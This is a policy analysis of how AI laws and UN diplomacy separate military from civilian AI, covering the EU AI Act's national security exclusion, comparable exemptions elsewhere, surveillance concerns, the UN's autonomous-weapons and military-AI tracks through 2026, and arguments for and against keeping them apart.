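The documents suggest that governments were thinking about policing as well as armies. In November 2023, during talks on the Act's limits on biometric systems, France wrote that it was "very important" to be able to search for people who displayed a religious belief or political opinion if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. This concerned a different part of the Act, but it shows the kind of freedom France wanted. A political motive would not make a government's treaty argument wrong, so that argument needs to be assessed separately.

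### Could the EU have regulated military AI?

The EU can legislate only under the powers its member states have given it in the treaties, and a law without a basis in those powers is invalid. The AI Act rests on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection, neither of which was designed for regulating armies. Recital 24 of the Act cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union to justify excluding both military and national security uses. It also says that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and other defence activities. For national security, it also cites the special operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it.

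This argument is strongest for operations, because the EU has no authority to tell the French army how to choose its targets or the French intelligence services how to follow a suspected spy.

The legal argument for excluding military uses is weaker for products. In 2009 the EU used its internal market powers to pass two directives on defence goods, one on how governments buy them and the other on how companies move them between member states. Governments can still claim an exception when their essential security interests are at stake. The EU might have taken the same approach to AI, for example by requiring basic documentation for systems that companies sell to armies, with an exception for sensitive cases. It is uncertain whether the Court would have accepted this, but the treaties don't obviously rule it out.

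Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, accepts that defence isn't an EU competence but thinks the case for purely national control is getting weaker. One reason she gives is that the technology has effects across borders. This makes cooperation more useful, but it doesn't give the EU any new powers. The other is that member states already cooperate through the European Defence Fund. This is better evidence, because the fund's rules already limit military AI. They deny money to lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, with some exceptions for defensive systems.

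But a condition on a grant is much weaker than a law, since a government can avoid the condition by paying for the weapon with its own money. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU institution has the authority to track an AI system after its project ends.

The Court's judgments also suggest that the EU could have regulated more than it did. In *La Quadrature du Net*, France had required telecoms companies to keep customers' data for security reasons. The Court held that EU law applied because the measure imposed duties on private firms, and that only purely governmental activity is exempt. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not make this distinction, so Vogiatzoglou concludes that it arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which would override the Act.

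That conclusion isn't certain. The judgments prevent a government from using national security to escape an EU law that already covers a company, but they don't clearly oblige the EU to write such a law. They do suggest that lawmakers could have regulated private suppliers to the security services more than they did. The treaty can therefore explain why the Act doesn't govern spies and soldiers, but not fully why it leaves out the companies that equip them.

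### Exemptions outside the EU

Several lawmakers with full power over defence have also exempted military and national security uses from their AI laws, which suggests that a lack of authority is not the main reason for these exemptions.

| Text | Status | What is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024; meant to bind the states that ratify it | National defence; also national security, if a state chooses |
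| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In effect since January 2026 | Designated systems used only for defence or security |
| ASEAN's guide on AI governance | Voluntary; published in 2024 | Military uses, and possibly dual-use ones |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In effect since August 2023 | Services that nobody offers to the public |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025 | AI in national security systems |

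The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has the clearest case for saying it lacks authority over military AI. Its 1949 founding statute puts national defence outside its remit, and Article 3(4) of its AI convention also excludes national defence. But the statute does not exclude national security, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly hears cases about intelligence services.

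The AI convention therefore lets states choose whether to apply it to activities that protect their national security (Article 3(2)). This exemption comes with the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou finds even this exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't exclude national security. In practice, it may differ little from the EU's exemption, since human rights treaties bind these states either way.

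South Korea's parliament can pass laws about the country's military, so a lack of authority can't explain why it exempted military AI. A presidential decree lists the exempt systems, which gives Korean companies more certainty than the EU's AI Act, under which suppliers and users first have to judge for themselves whether their purpose is excluded. But the decree also lets the government decide which systems are exempt.

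ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has only a voluntary guide. As Viveros Álvarez points out, the guide applies to AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications" without defining dual-use or including any provisions for it. The phrase could mean that the guide covers dual-use products as well as non-military ones, or that it covers only products that are neither military nor dual-use. A company in Jakarta that makes mapping software for both farmers and the army couldn't tell from the text whether the guide covers its software.

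China's interim measures don't need a military exemption because they cover only generative AI services for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to an internal planning tool, whether an army or a bank uses it. China also separates military and civilian rules in other laws, even though its policy of merging military and civilian technology is the most explicit of any country. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

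In the United States, the executive branch has separate rules for civilian and national security AI, although the president has authority over both and could have issued one set. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight. It doesn't apply to AI in a "national security system", a legal term for systems used in intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. Systems for routine administration don't count, so the Pentagon's payroll software can fall under the civilian rules. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024.

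Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, confirm that exemptions for defence and national security are common in the EU and 19 other places that have no leading AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. They left both fields out of their own mapping because governments often don't publish the rules, and a researcher can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. The study is therefore good evidence that civilian frameworks often exclude armies, but not that those armies have no AI rules.

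Schwab and colleagues also found that only 22 percent of the general-purpose AI provisions they mapped were in binding law. In many of these places, then, the military is often exempt from guidance that companies could ignore as well.

A lack of authority is a good explanation for the Council of Europe's exclusion of defence and a partial one for the EU's exemption. It doesn't explain the choices of South Korea, China or the United States, where governments must have had other reasons, such as secrecy. It also doesn't justify inaction by national parliaments in Europe, since the French parliament, for example, can regulate the French army's AI even if the EU can't.

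### Surveillance and policing

Many of the Act's critics worry more about domestic surveillance than about weapons. Intelligence services work on national security, but so do some police units, and the boundary between national security and law enforcement is unclear. The Act counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, and under the Commission's guidelines the Act covers all such police work. Yet the Court's standard example of a national security threat is terrorism, which the police also fight.

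The Court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, while public security also covers the general, permanent risk of crime and unrest. Vogiatzoglou notes in her Verfassungsblog essay that nobody can apply this distinction in advance when putting a system on the market. In practice, the agency's job may determine whether the Act applies, even though the test is supposed to depend on purpose. The police and an intelligence service could run the same face recognition software in the same railway station to find the same suspect, and the Act might apply only to the police.

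Maggiore and colleagues warn that the police could now use AI surveillance against climate protests if they had national security concerns. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because policing a protest is ordinarily law enforcement. But a government could reject that reading or assign the surveillance to its intelligence service.

Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, collect cases that they think show the danger. In 2018 the Spanish government cited national security when it refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Serbia, which isn't in the EU, gave the same reason for denying its equality commissioner access to an algorithm used in social services. Hungary banned Pride events in 2025 and allowed face recognition to identify people who took part.

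None of these governments relied on Article 2(3). The Spanish and Serbian systems were older than the Act, and Prabu and Wisniak acknowledge that Hungary hadn't invoked the exemption. The cases are good evidence that governments stretch the idea of national security, sometimes absurdly, but not that any government has yet abused this article. Such abuse would be hard to detect, since the programmes are often classified.

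Some of the freedom that critics object to comes from parts of the Act other than the national security exclusion. Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* lists exemptions that give police and migration authorities many ways to use technologies that the Act appears to ban. For example, police may use live face recognition in public places to find suspects in certain serious crimes. These exemptions would remain even if the EU deleted the national security exclusion.

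Defenders of the exclusion reply that other laws still apply. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer and a critic of how states use algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues that it was "not correct" to assume that everything the Act exempts is allowed, because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. EU data protection law has its own exception for national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the law still applies when a security service uses data that private companies collected. That would include much of the data that AI surveillance needs. The European Court of Human Rights can also review spying that governments do without private companies. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it.

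This reply shows that exempt surveillance is still subject to law, but these remedies are slow. The first applicants in the British case went to the court in 2013, eight years before the final judgment. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give access to BOSCO's code, seven years after the request. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected often can't complain or don't expect anyone to listen.

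From December 2027, the AI Act will generally require a police force to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it. An intelligence service using the same system for national security will have no such duty under the Act, though national law or data protection law may require a similar assessment.

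## Why does the United Nations discuss military and civilian AI separately?

Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed AI on two tracks since 2024, separating military from civilian AI as lawmakers in the European Union and South Korea have done. The civilian track covers development, human rights and access to technology, and its founding texts exclude military use. The military track covers weapons and warfare. Each track has its own sponsors, meetings and experts, although the same 193 governments can take part in both.

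The United Nations discusses military and civilian AI separately partly because the General Assembly divides much of its work among six main committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, and the Second handles economics and development. Governments usually send different diplomats to each, and different ministries brief them. A government that drafts a resolution on AI has to decide which committee to present it to. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, but they can set up panels and meetings.

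The technology itself doesn't determine which forum discusses it. The UN's debate on autonomous weapons began in the Human Rights Council in 2013, when Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Council to call for a moratorium on them. Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) the following year, and the main talks have stayed there since.

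### The civilian track

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. It encourages governments to develop safeguards for AI and to help poorer countries use the technology, but it covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain". On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. It was also limited to non-military AI and passed without a vote. The United States and China each supported the other's resolution.

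The restriction is easy to apply to a finished product, such as a service that monitors crops, but much harder to apply to the training of a general-purpose model. The resolution leaves unclear whether its principles cover training if the developer later sells the model to both hospitals and armies.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a long statement of shared aims, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Military AI appears in the Pact's chapter on peace and security, where governments promised to keep assessing its risks and to continue talks about autonomous weapons. Civilian AI is covered in the Compact, where governments also promised to create two new bodies. The Assembly set these up without a vote on 26 August 2025.

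The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits every year without recommending policies. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly planned its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both mandates cover only the non-military domain. On a plain reading, the panel could assess how often a language model makes mistakes when summarising documents, but not what happens when an army relies on those summaries.

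Agreement on the panel soon broke down. The Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong objections from the United States (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Paraguay cast the other vote against (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026).

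### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2016 its members set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The group doesn't deal with most other military AI, such as software for logistics or intelligence analysis. Anyone may attend, but only the convention's 128 member states make decisions, and any one of them can block a decision.

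In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group finished on 5 September 2026. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text isn't binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks.

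An earlier draft might have been stronger. Citing a report based on anonymous sources, Yu (2026) writes in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text during the last 15 hours. They reportedly deleted wording that would have required armed forces to operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

Governments impatient with the CCW have also taken autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. Austria has led a series of resolutions there. The First Committee approved the first in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with India and Russia among the opponents, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. In the most recent count, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop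 Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These resolutions put pressure on the CCW without replacing it. In the 2025 resolution, for example, the Assembly called on the convention's members to complete their work. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin observe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that discussions of autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. The Geneva talks also continued.

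### REAIM and the Political Declaration

Governments first discussed the rest of military AI outside the UN, at the REAIM summits in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ministers, companies and researchers attend the summits, and the closing statements are not binding.

The United States and China have stopped endorsing the summits' statements. Both were among the roughly 60 governments that endorsed the one in The Hague, but China didn't endorse the one in Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The organisers have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's analysis of the various forums, *AI in the Military Domain*.

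The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. They promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, to train the people who use military AI, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no means of enforcement, and Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on it.

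### Military AI reaches the General Assembly

In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two summits, brought military AI to the First Committee. The committee approved their resolution by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 6 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 that December. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report "with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This was presumably meant to avoid duplicating the CCW talks, but it divided military AI between two forums. The CCW is the main forum for discussing a drone that chooses its own target, while the General Assembly discusses software that recommends the same target to an officer.

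The two governments returned with a new text a year later. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate told the committee that the strong support for the first text had encouraged them. On 6 November 2025 the committee approved the new text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The main change was that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, now voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

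The resolution itself called only for a three-day meeting and a written summary of the discussion. The American objection makes more sense as a refusal to take a first step, since one UN meeting often leads to another.

On the same day, the committee voted on a separate text about AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of the use of these weapons. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States again voted against. This text, which dealt with the weapons that matter most to the major powers, had much less support than the one on military AI in general.

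The full Assembly adopted the Dutch and Korean text on 1 December 2025, as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions.

### The June 2026 exchanges

The meeting, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, was the first under UN auspices on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Its agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2026), started with the Secretary-General's report. The mandate allowed researchers, companies and civil society groups to take part alongside governments.

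Experts described how armed forces already use AI, including the Maven system that helped American forces identify targets in Iran. Many participants worried that faster decisions leave commanders less time for judgement, which could lead to civilian deaths and unintended escalation. They proposed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They didn't agree on any of these, but most wanted to continue talking.

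Most of the governments present wanted a permanent UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join and which works on a topic the Assembly chooses. Several thought such a group would achieve more if it focused on specific subjects, such as the design of responsible systems or confidence-building measures (steps that reduce the risk of misunderstandings, like notifying other countries of a test).

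The United States didn't attend. Earlier in 2026, it had opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every member state and makes recommendations by consensus. As a result, the commission could only meet informally to discuss its working methods. American officials argue that letting the UN determine the future of AI violates national sovereignty, an objection that applies equally to civilian and military AI.

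Russia did attend, and submitted a working paper. It said it could accept talks on military AI if they worked by consensus and included all the major powers, but firmly opposed binding measures. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions. Russia also proposed holding future talks in the Disarmament Commission, though it knew that the United States had just kept that body from meeting formally, and Just Security suspects that the proposal was meant to make mischief.

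China voted for resolution 80/58 and supported a new UN process. At a meeting on military AI in Geneva, it raised a complaint about civilian regulation, accusing the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China also supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper to the CCW it proposed banning only "unacceptable" ones, whose features include being impossible to stop once active. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign this ban and keep most of its programmes.

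### What happened in autumn 2026

The First Committee would vote in October, but the CCW wouldn't decide the future of its own talks until its Review Conference in November. Governments therefore had to choose between setting up a new process on military AI, which risked duplicating the CCW's work, and waiting a year.

The First Committee took a middle course on 30 October, adopting a third Dutch and Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The wording suggests continued discussion, which falls short of the working group that many governments had asked for in June.

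The CCW conference ended on 21 November, a day later than planned. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members extended the talks for two years, aiming to develop rules by 2028. Many of them wanted a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement doesn't settle whether future measures will be legally binding.

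A few days later, the Second Committee voted on a Russian resolution on non-military uses of AI in development. The resolution affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on this subject and supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*.

Very few of the objections were about AI itself. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before it began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate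 meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

Russia replied that its text didn't duplicate anything. Its deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text had won the support of countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of a few states and corporations, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026). Cuba similarly argued that developing countries should have a say in the rules.

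### Bodies that cover both

National leaders don't keep to these divisions when they speak at the UN. In the general debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

The Security Council doesn't need to separate military and civilian AI, because it can discuss any threat to international peace. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and in September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres told it that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". In November 2026 Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, warned the council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working cyberattack. Such attacks concern hospitals and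 banks as much as armies. The council can also make binding decisions, which the General Assembly can't. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them, and the council has used its meetings on AI mainly for speeches.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026, the last day of the exchanges. Its director, Robin Geiss, said all five of those countries had helped to fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). So the United States helped to fund the centre even though it stayed away from the governments' meeting on the same subject, perhaps because a research centre can't create obligations.

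Some of the centre's work covers both military and civilian AI. One project is developing voluntary guidelines for companies, whose early design choices can later affect how reliable a military system is. Another studies the misuse of AI by armed groups, many of which rely on civilian products. In October the centre also planned to launch a forum on military AI for people from every relevant sector, although Geiss was vague about what it would do.

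The First Committee also discusses civilian technology when a government has a security complaint about access to it. China sponsors a resolution there on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, aimed largely at export controls like the American restrictions on chips. The full Assembly adopted the latest version by early December 2026, according to *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

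### Does leaving out the military make agreement easier?

The main argument for discussing military and civilian AI separately, apart from habit, is that it makes civilian agreements easier to negotiate. Governments that can agree on AI for schools and clinics might never adopt a text that also restricted their armies. The votes since 2024 provide a rough test of this argument.

| Date | Text | Domain | Result |
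|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Non-military | No vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on building AI capacity | Non-military | No vote |
| November 2024 | Dutch and Korean resolution | Military | 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions |
| August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Non-military | No vote |
| November 2025 | Second Dutch and Korean resolution | Military | 166 to 5, with 5 abstentions |
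| February 2026 | Members of the Scientific Panel | Non-military | 117 to 2 |
| October 2026 | Third Dutch and Korean resolution | Military | 171 in favour |
| November 2026 | Russian resolution on AI and development | Non-military | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

*The results for the three military resolutions and the Russian resolution are committee votes.*

The votes of 2024 fit the argument well. Russia and North Korea let both civilian resolutions pass without a vote, then opposed the military one within months. The technology and the governments were the same, so the subject probably made a difference. But it wasn't the only difference, because Russia also resented the military resolution's sponsors for leaving it out of their summits. Since only two countries voted against the military resolution, one covering both domains might still have passed easily, though not by consensus.

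No government has put such a combined resolution to a vote. The Pact for the Future comes closest, because it covered both kinds of AI in a single package and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment about interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Pact is some evidence that including military AI doesn't have to prevent a wider agreement, but its promises on the subject were so mild that governments had little reason to object.

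By late 2026 the pattern had reversed. The Russian text left out military AI and still drew 57 votes against, while the Dutch and Korean text on military AI had won more than twice as many supporters as the Russian text a month earlier. Much of the opposition to the Russian text was about timing and procedure, and Russia was fighting a war in Europe. A text from Kenya or Brazil might have done much better. So the vote shows that leaving out military AI isn't enough to produce agreement, but it doesn't show that leaving it out is useless.

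The change in American policy explains more of the difference between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the United States wrote the first civilian resolution and voted for the first military one. Since late 2025 it has voted against texts on both tracks because it objects to the UN governing AI at all, and excluding military AI from a text doesn't address that objection.

Consensus has also become rarer on subjects unrelated to AI. The Second Committee approved 13 texts in the session that included the Russian resolution, and 12 of them needed a vote. In 2025 the First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 texts, according to the United Nations. In October 2026, 178 countries voted for a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, and only the United States voted against it. That resolution had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択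 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

The argument that leaving out military AI makes agreement easier is therefore plausible for 2024, when the United States, Russia and China were all willing to accept a UN text on civilian AI. Leaving it out removed a likely reason for a country to object. The argument is much weaker now that one of the three rejects the UN's role in both military and civilian AI.

### What consensus rules have done to the military track

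On the military track, the consensus rule has probably mattered at least as much as the choice of subject. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2026 they gave themselves until 2028. Because every member must agree, those most reluctant to accept limits have the most influence over the wording. If Yu's account is right, this happened in the last hours of the September talks.

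The rule has some advantages. The United States and Russia took part in the CCW talks and accepted the September text, so they can't easily dismiss it as other countries' work. Governments with large armies also value the rule because it lets them block any outcome they think would endanger their security. Just Security cites this as the reason many of them want autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW.

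The General Assembly has moved faster by voting. In two years it went from a first resolution on military AI to a report, a meeting and a plan for further dialogue, despite Russian and then American opposition. But none of these limits what an army may do, and the Assembly couldn't make the United States attend the meeting.

Governments faced the same trade-off over landmines. In 1996 CCW members could agree only on modest restrictions. A group of countries then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW and signed it in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, but they might again get a strong text without the countries that have the largest arsenals.

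Merging the two tracks wouldn't remove this problem. If a joint forum made decisions by consensus, a dispute over weapons could hold up rules on medical AI. If it decided by majority vote, the largest military powers could stay away, as the United States did in June. Just Security suggests that a new UN process on military AI could require consensus for its results, so that Washington and Moscow would know they could block anything they found unacceptable. That might satisfy Russia, which has asked for this rule, but it would do less to bring back the United States, which mainly objects to the UN having any role.

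## What is the case for keeping them separate?

Many civilian AI laws and talks exclude military AI, partly because some lawmakers lack authority over armies and partly because diplomats found civilian agreements easier to reach without it. Neither reason is evidence that the separation benefits anyone. The arguments for a benefit concern the law of war, secrecy, trade, civilian rights, and the safety of people who rely on the same computers as an army.

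### War has its own law and experts

Product regulators usually ask whether something will injure people when they use it as intended. Missile guidance software will injure people when used as intended, and humanitarian law often permits this, so rules written for hiring software or medical devices are based on the wrong question for military AI. Military lawyers and weapons engineers know what to ask instead, and they mostly work for defence ministries or arms control bodies. If both points hold, these specialists should write the rules for military AI and check that armies follow them.

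Italy and Russia both appeal to expertise in their submissions to the Secretary-General's 2025 report. Italy calls the CCW "by far the most suitable forum" for weapons because it brings diplomatic, legal and military specialists together. Russia wants the CCW's expert group to discuss military AI in general, and says the group can balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia can also block any decision there, which may be another reason it prefers the group.

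A form of product approval for weapons already exists. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use.

Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, gives another reason to doubt that civilian rules would work for military AI. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, points out that these rules work best when whoever adopts a faulty product bears the consequences of its failure. Doctors are slow to take up AI tools partly because patients can sue them. An army that adopts AI early may gain an advantage over its enemy, while taxpayers pay for the systems that fail and civilians in the war zone suffer from the mistakes. The Pentagon has also told officials, in its AI strategy, to review the funding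 of exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Asking an organisation to manage its own risks is unlikely to work when it has such strong reasons to adopt AI quickly.

But the law of war also has gaps. According to Sullivan, the Lavender and Gospel systems let Israeli forces increase the targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Commanders judge proportionality strike by strike. Suppose each of 100 strikes is likely to kill two civilians, and two deaths aren't excessive for any single strike. On his account, all 100 strikes can be lawful without anyone having to weigh the 200 deaths together.

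Much military AI also has little to do with attacks. Japan's defence ministry lists seven priority uses, including logistics and office administration as well as target detection. To reduce the risks, the ministry refers to AI guidelines that Japan published for ordinary businesses. Military bodies also don't have all the relevant experts, and soldiers and diplomats who understand war well may have a poor understanding of machine learning. The Secretary-General notes that much AI expertise is outside governments, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions of military rules.

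Defenders of separation can answer that a military rulebook may borrow from civilian ones, as Japan's ministry does. That is a good answer, but it narrows the argument to decisions about force and doesn't explain why an army's payroll software needs special rules. Sullivan himself wants legal requirements to apply from the design stage, with stronger review before armies use a system, rather than an exemption.

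### Secrecy

Civilian regulation depends heavily on outsiders finding faults. For example, a judge notices that a chatbot has invented a legal citation, or a rejected applicant sues over a biased hiring tool. Sullivan explains that this rarely happens with military AI because classification keeps the data from independent researchers and governments can invoke state secrets to defeat lawsuits. Even the army may not learn of an error, because people in a war zone often can't establish whether a target was what they thought it was. He cites military research that attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

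Some of this secrecy is justified. If a public register showed that a targeting system confuses tanks with lorries in snow, an enemy would know when to attack. Civilian disclosure rules would therefore either do damage or, more likely, go unenforced. The EU's lawmakers made a similar point when they cited the special operational needs of national security work.

Outsiders could test military AI without exposing secrets, because an inspector can test a system without publishing the results. Since the 1980s, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen realistic trials of new weapons, independently of the officials who buy them. The director can send Congress classified reports. In Britain, senior judges review warrants for secret surveillance. Either model could work for a targeting system.

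Secret oversight is fragile, though. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by about half, and few members of the public could notice the effect. Cleared inspectors also can't replace the thousands of ordinary users who find faults in a commercial product. So secrecy makes military AI harder to regulate, but the usual remedy would be an inspectorate with more independence and legal protection than a civilian one needs.

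Secrecy is a poor reason to exempt the general-purpose model underneath a military system. If a developer sells the same model to hospitals, the model's documentation and test results reveal little about the army. The sensitive parts are the army's prompts, data and targets. A law could require the developer to document the model and have inspectors with security clearances check how the army uses it.

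### Trade and access for developing countries

Security officials tend to control a dangerous technology by restricting who can have it. If one set of rules covered military and civilian AI, these officials would gain influence over civilian products, and countries that import most of their AI could lose access to those products.

Several developing countries objected to limits on access to technology in their submissions to the Secretary-General. India asked that nobody restrict access to technology for development, and that any rules apply to uses of AI, not its components. Egypt opposed "discriminatory export controls" and wanted talks to focus on the military domain, apart from wider security questions. Indonesia warned against conditions that would limit poorer countries' access. Japan, a rich country with a large technology industry, thinks debates that treat particular AI technologies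 as a problem could discourage civilian innovation.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that as the barriers between civilian and military AI erode, governments may stop scientists from publishing or travelling. Officials who don't know how much a discovery matters for security may restrict it as a precaution.

However, many restrictions have arrived without joint rules. The United States imposed its 2022 chip controls alone, and they applied to civilian buyers in China. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on access to AI, which covers only civilian uses. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, used the occasion to criticise a proposed American rule against investing in Chinese AI. Excluding military AI from the resolution did not prevent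 the rule from taking effect in January 2025.

A joint agreement might even protect trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both armies and industry, and its members promise to promote trade in chemicals for permitted purposes. Developing countries have some reason to distrust such promises, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. But after India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers formed a group outside the treaty to restrict nuclear exports. The group's guidelines also apply to exports to treaty members.

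The submissions are better evidence of a fear of export controls than of support for siloed governance. Indonesia, for example, wants rules on military AI to address technology companies as well as states. Whether the forum is joint or separate, governments that depend on imports could insist on guaranteed access, but they would need the exporters to agree.

### Security exceptions in civilian law

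If lawmakers tried to cover armies and companies in one act, defence ministries would probably demand broad exceptions. Police forces, border agencies and their suppliers might then use the same exceptions, and people would lose protections they would have had under a purely civilian law. It may be safer to leave armies out and keep the rest of the law strict.

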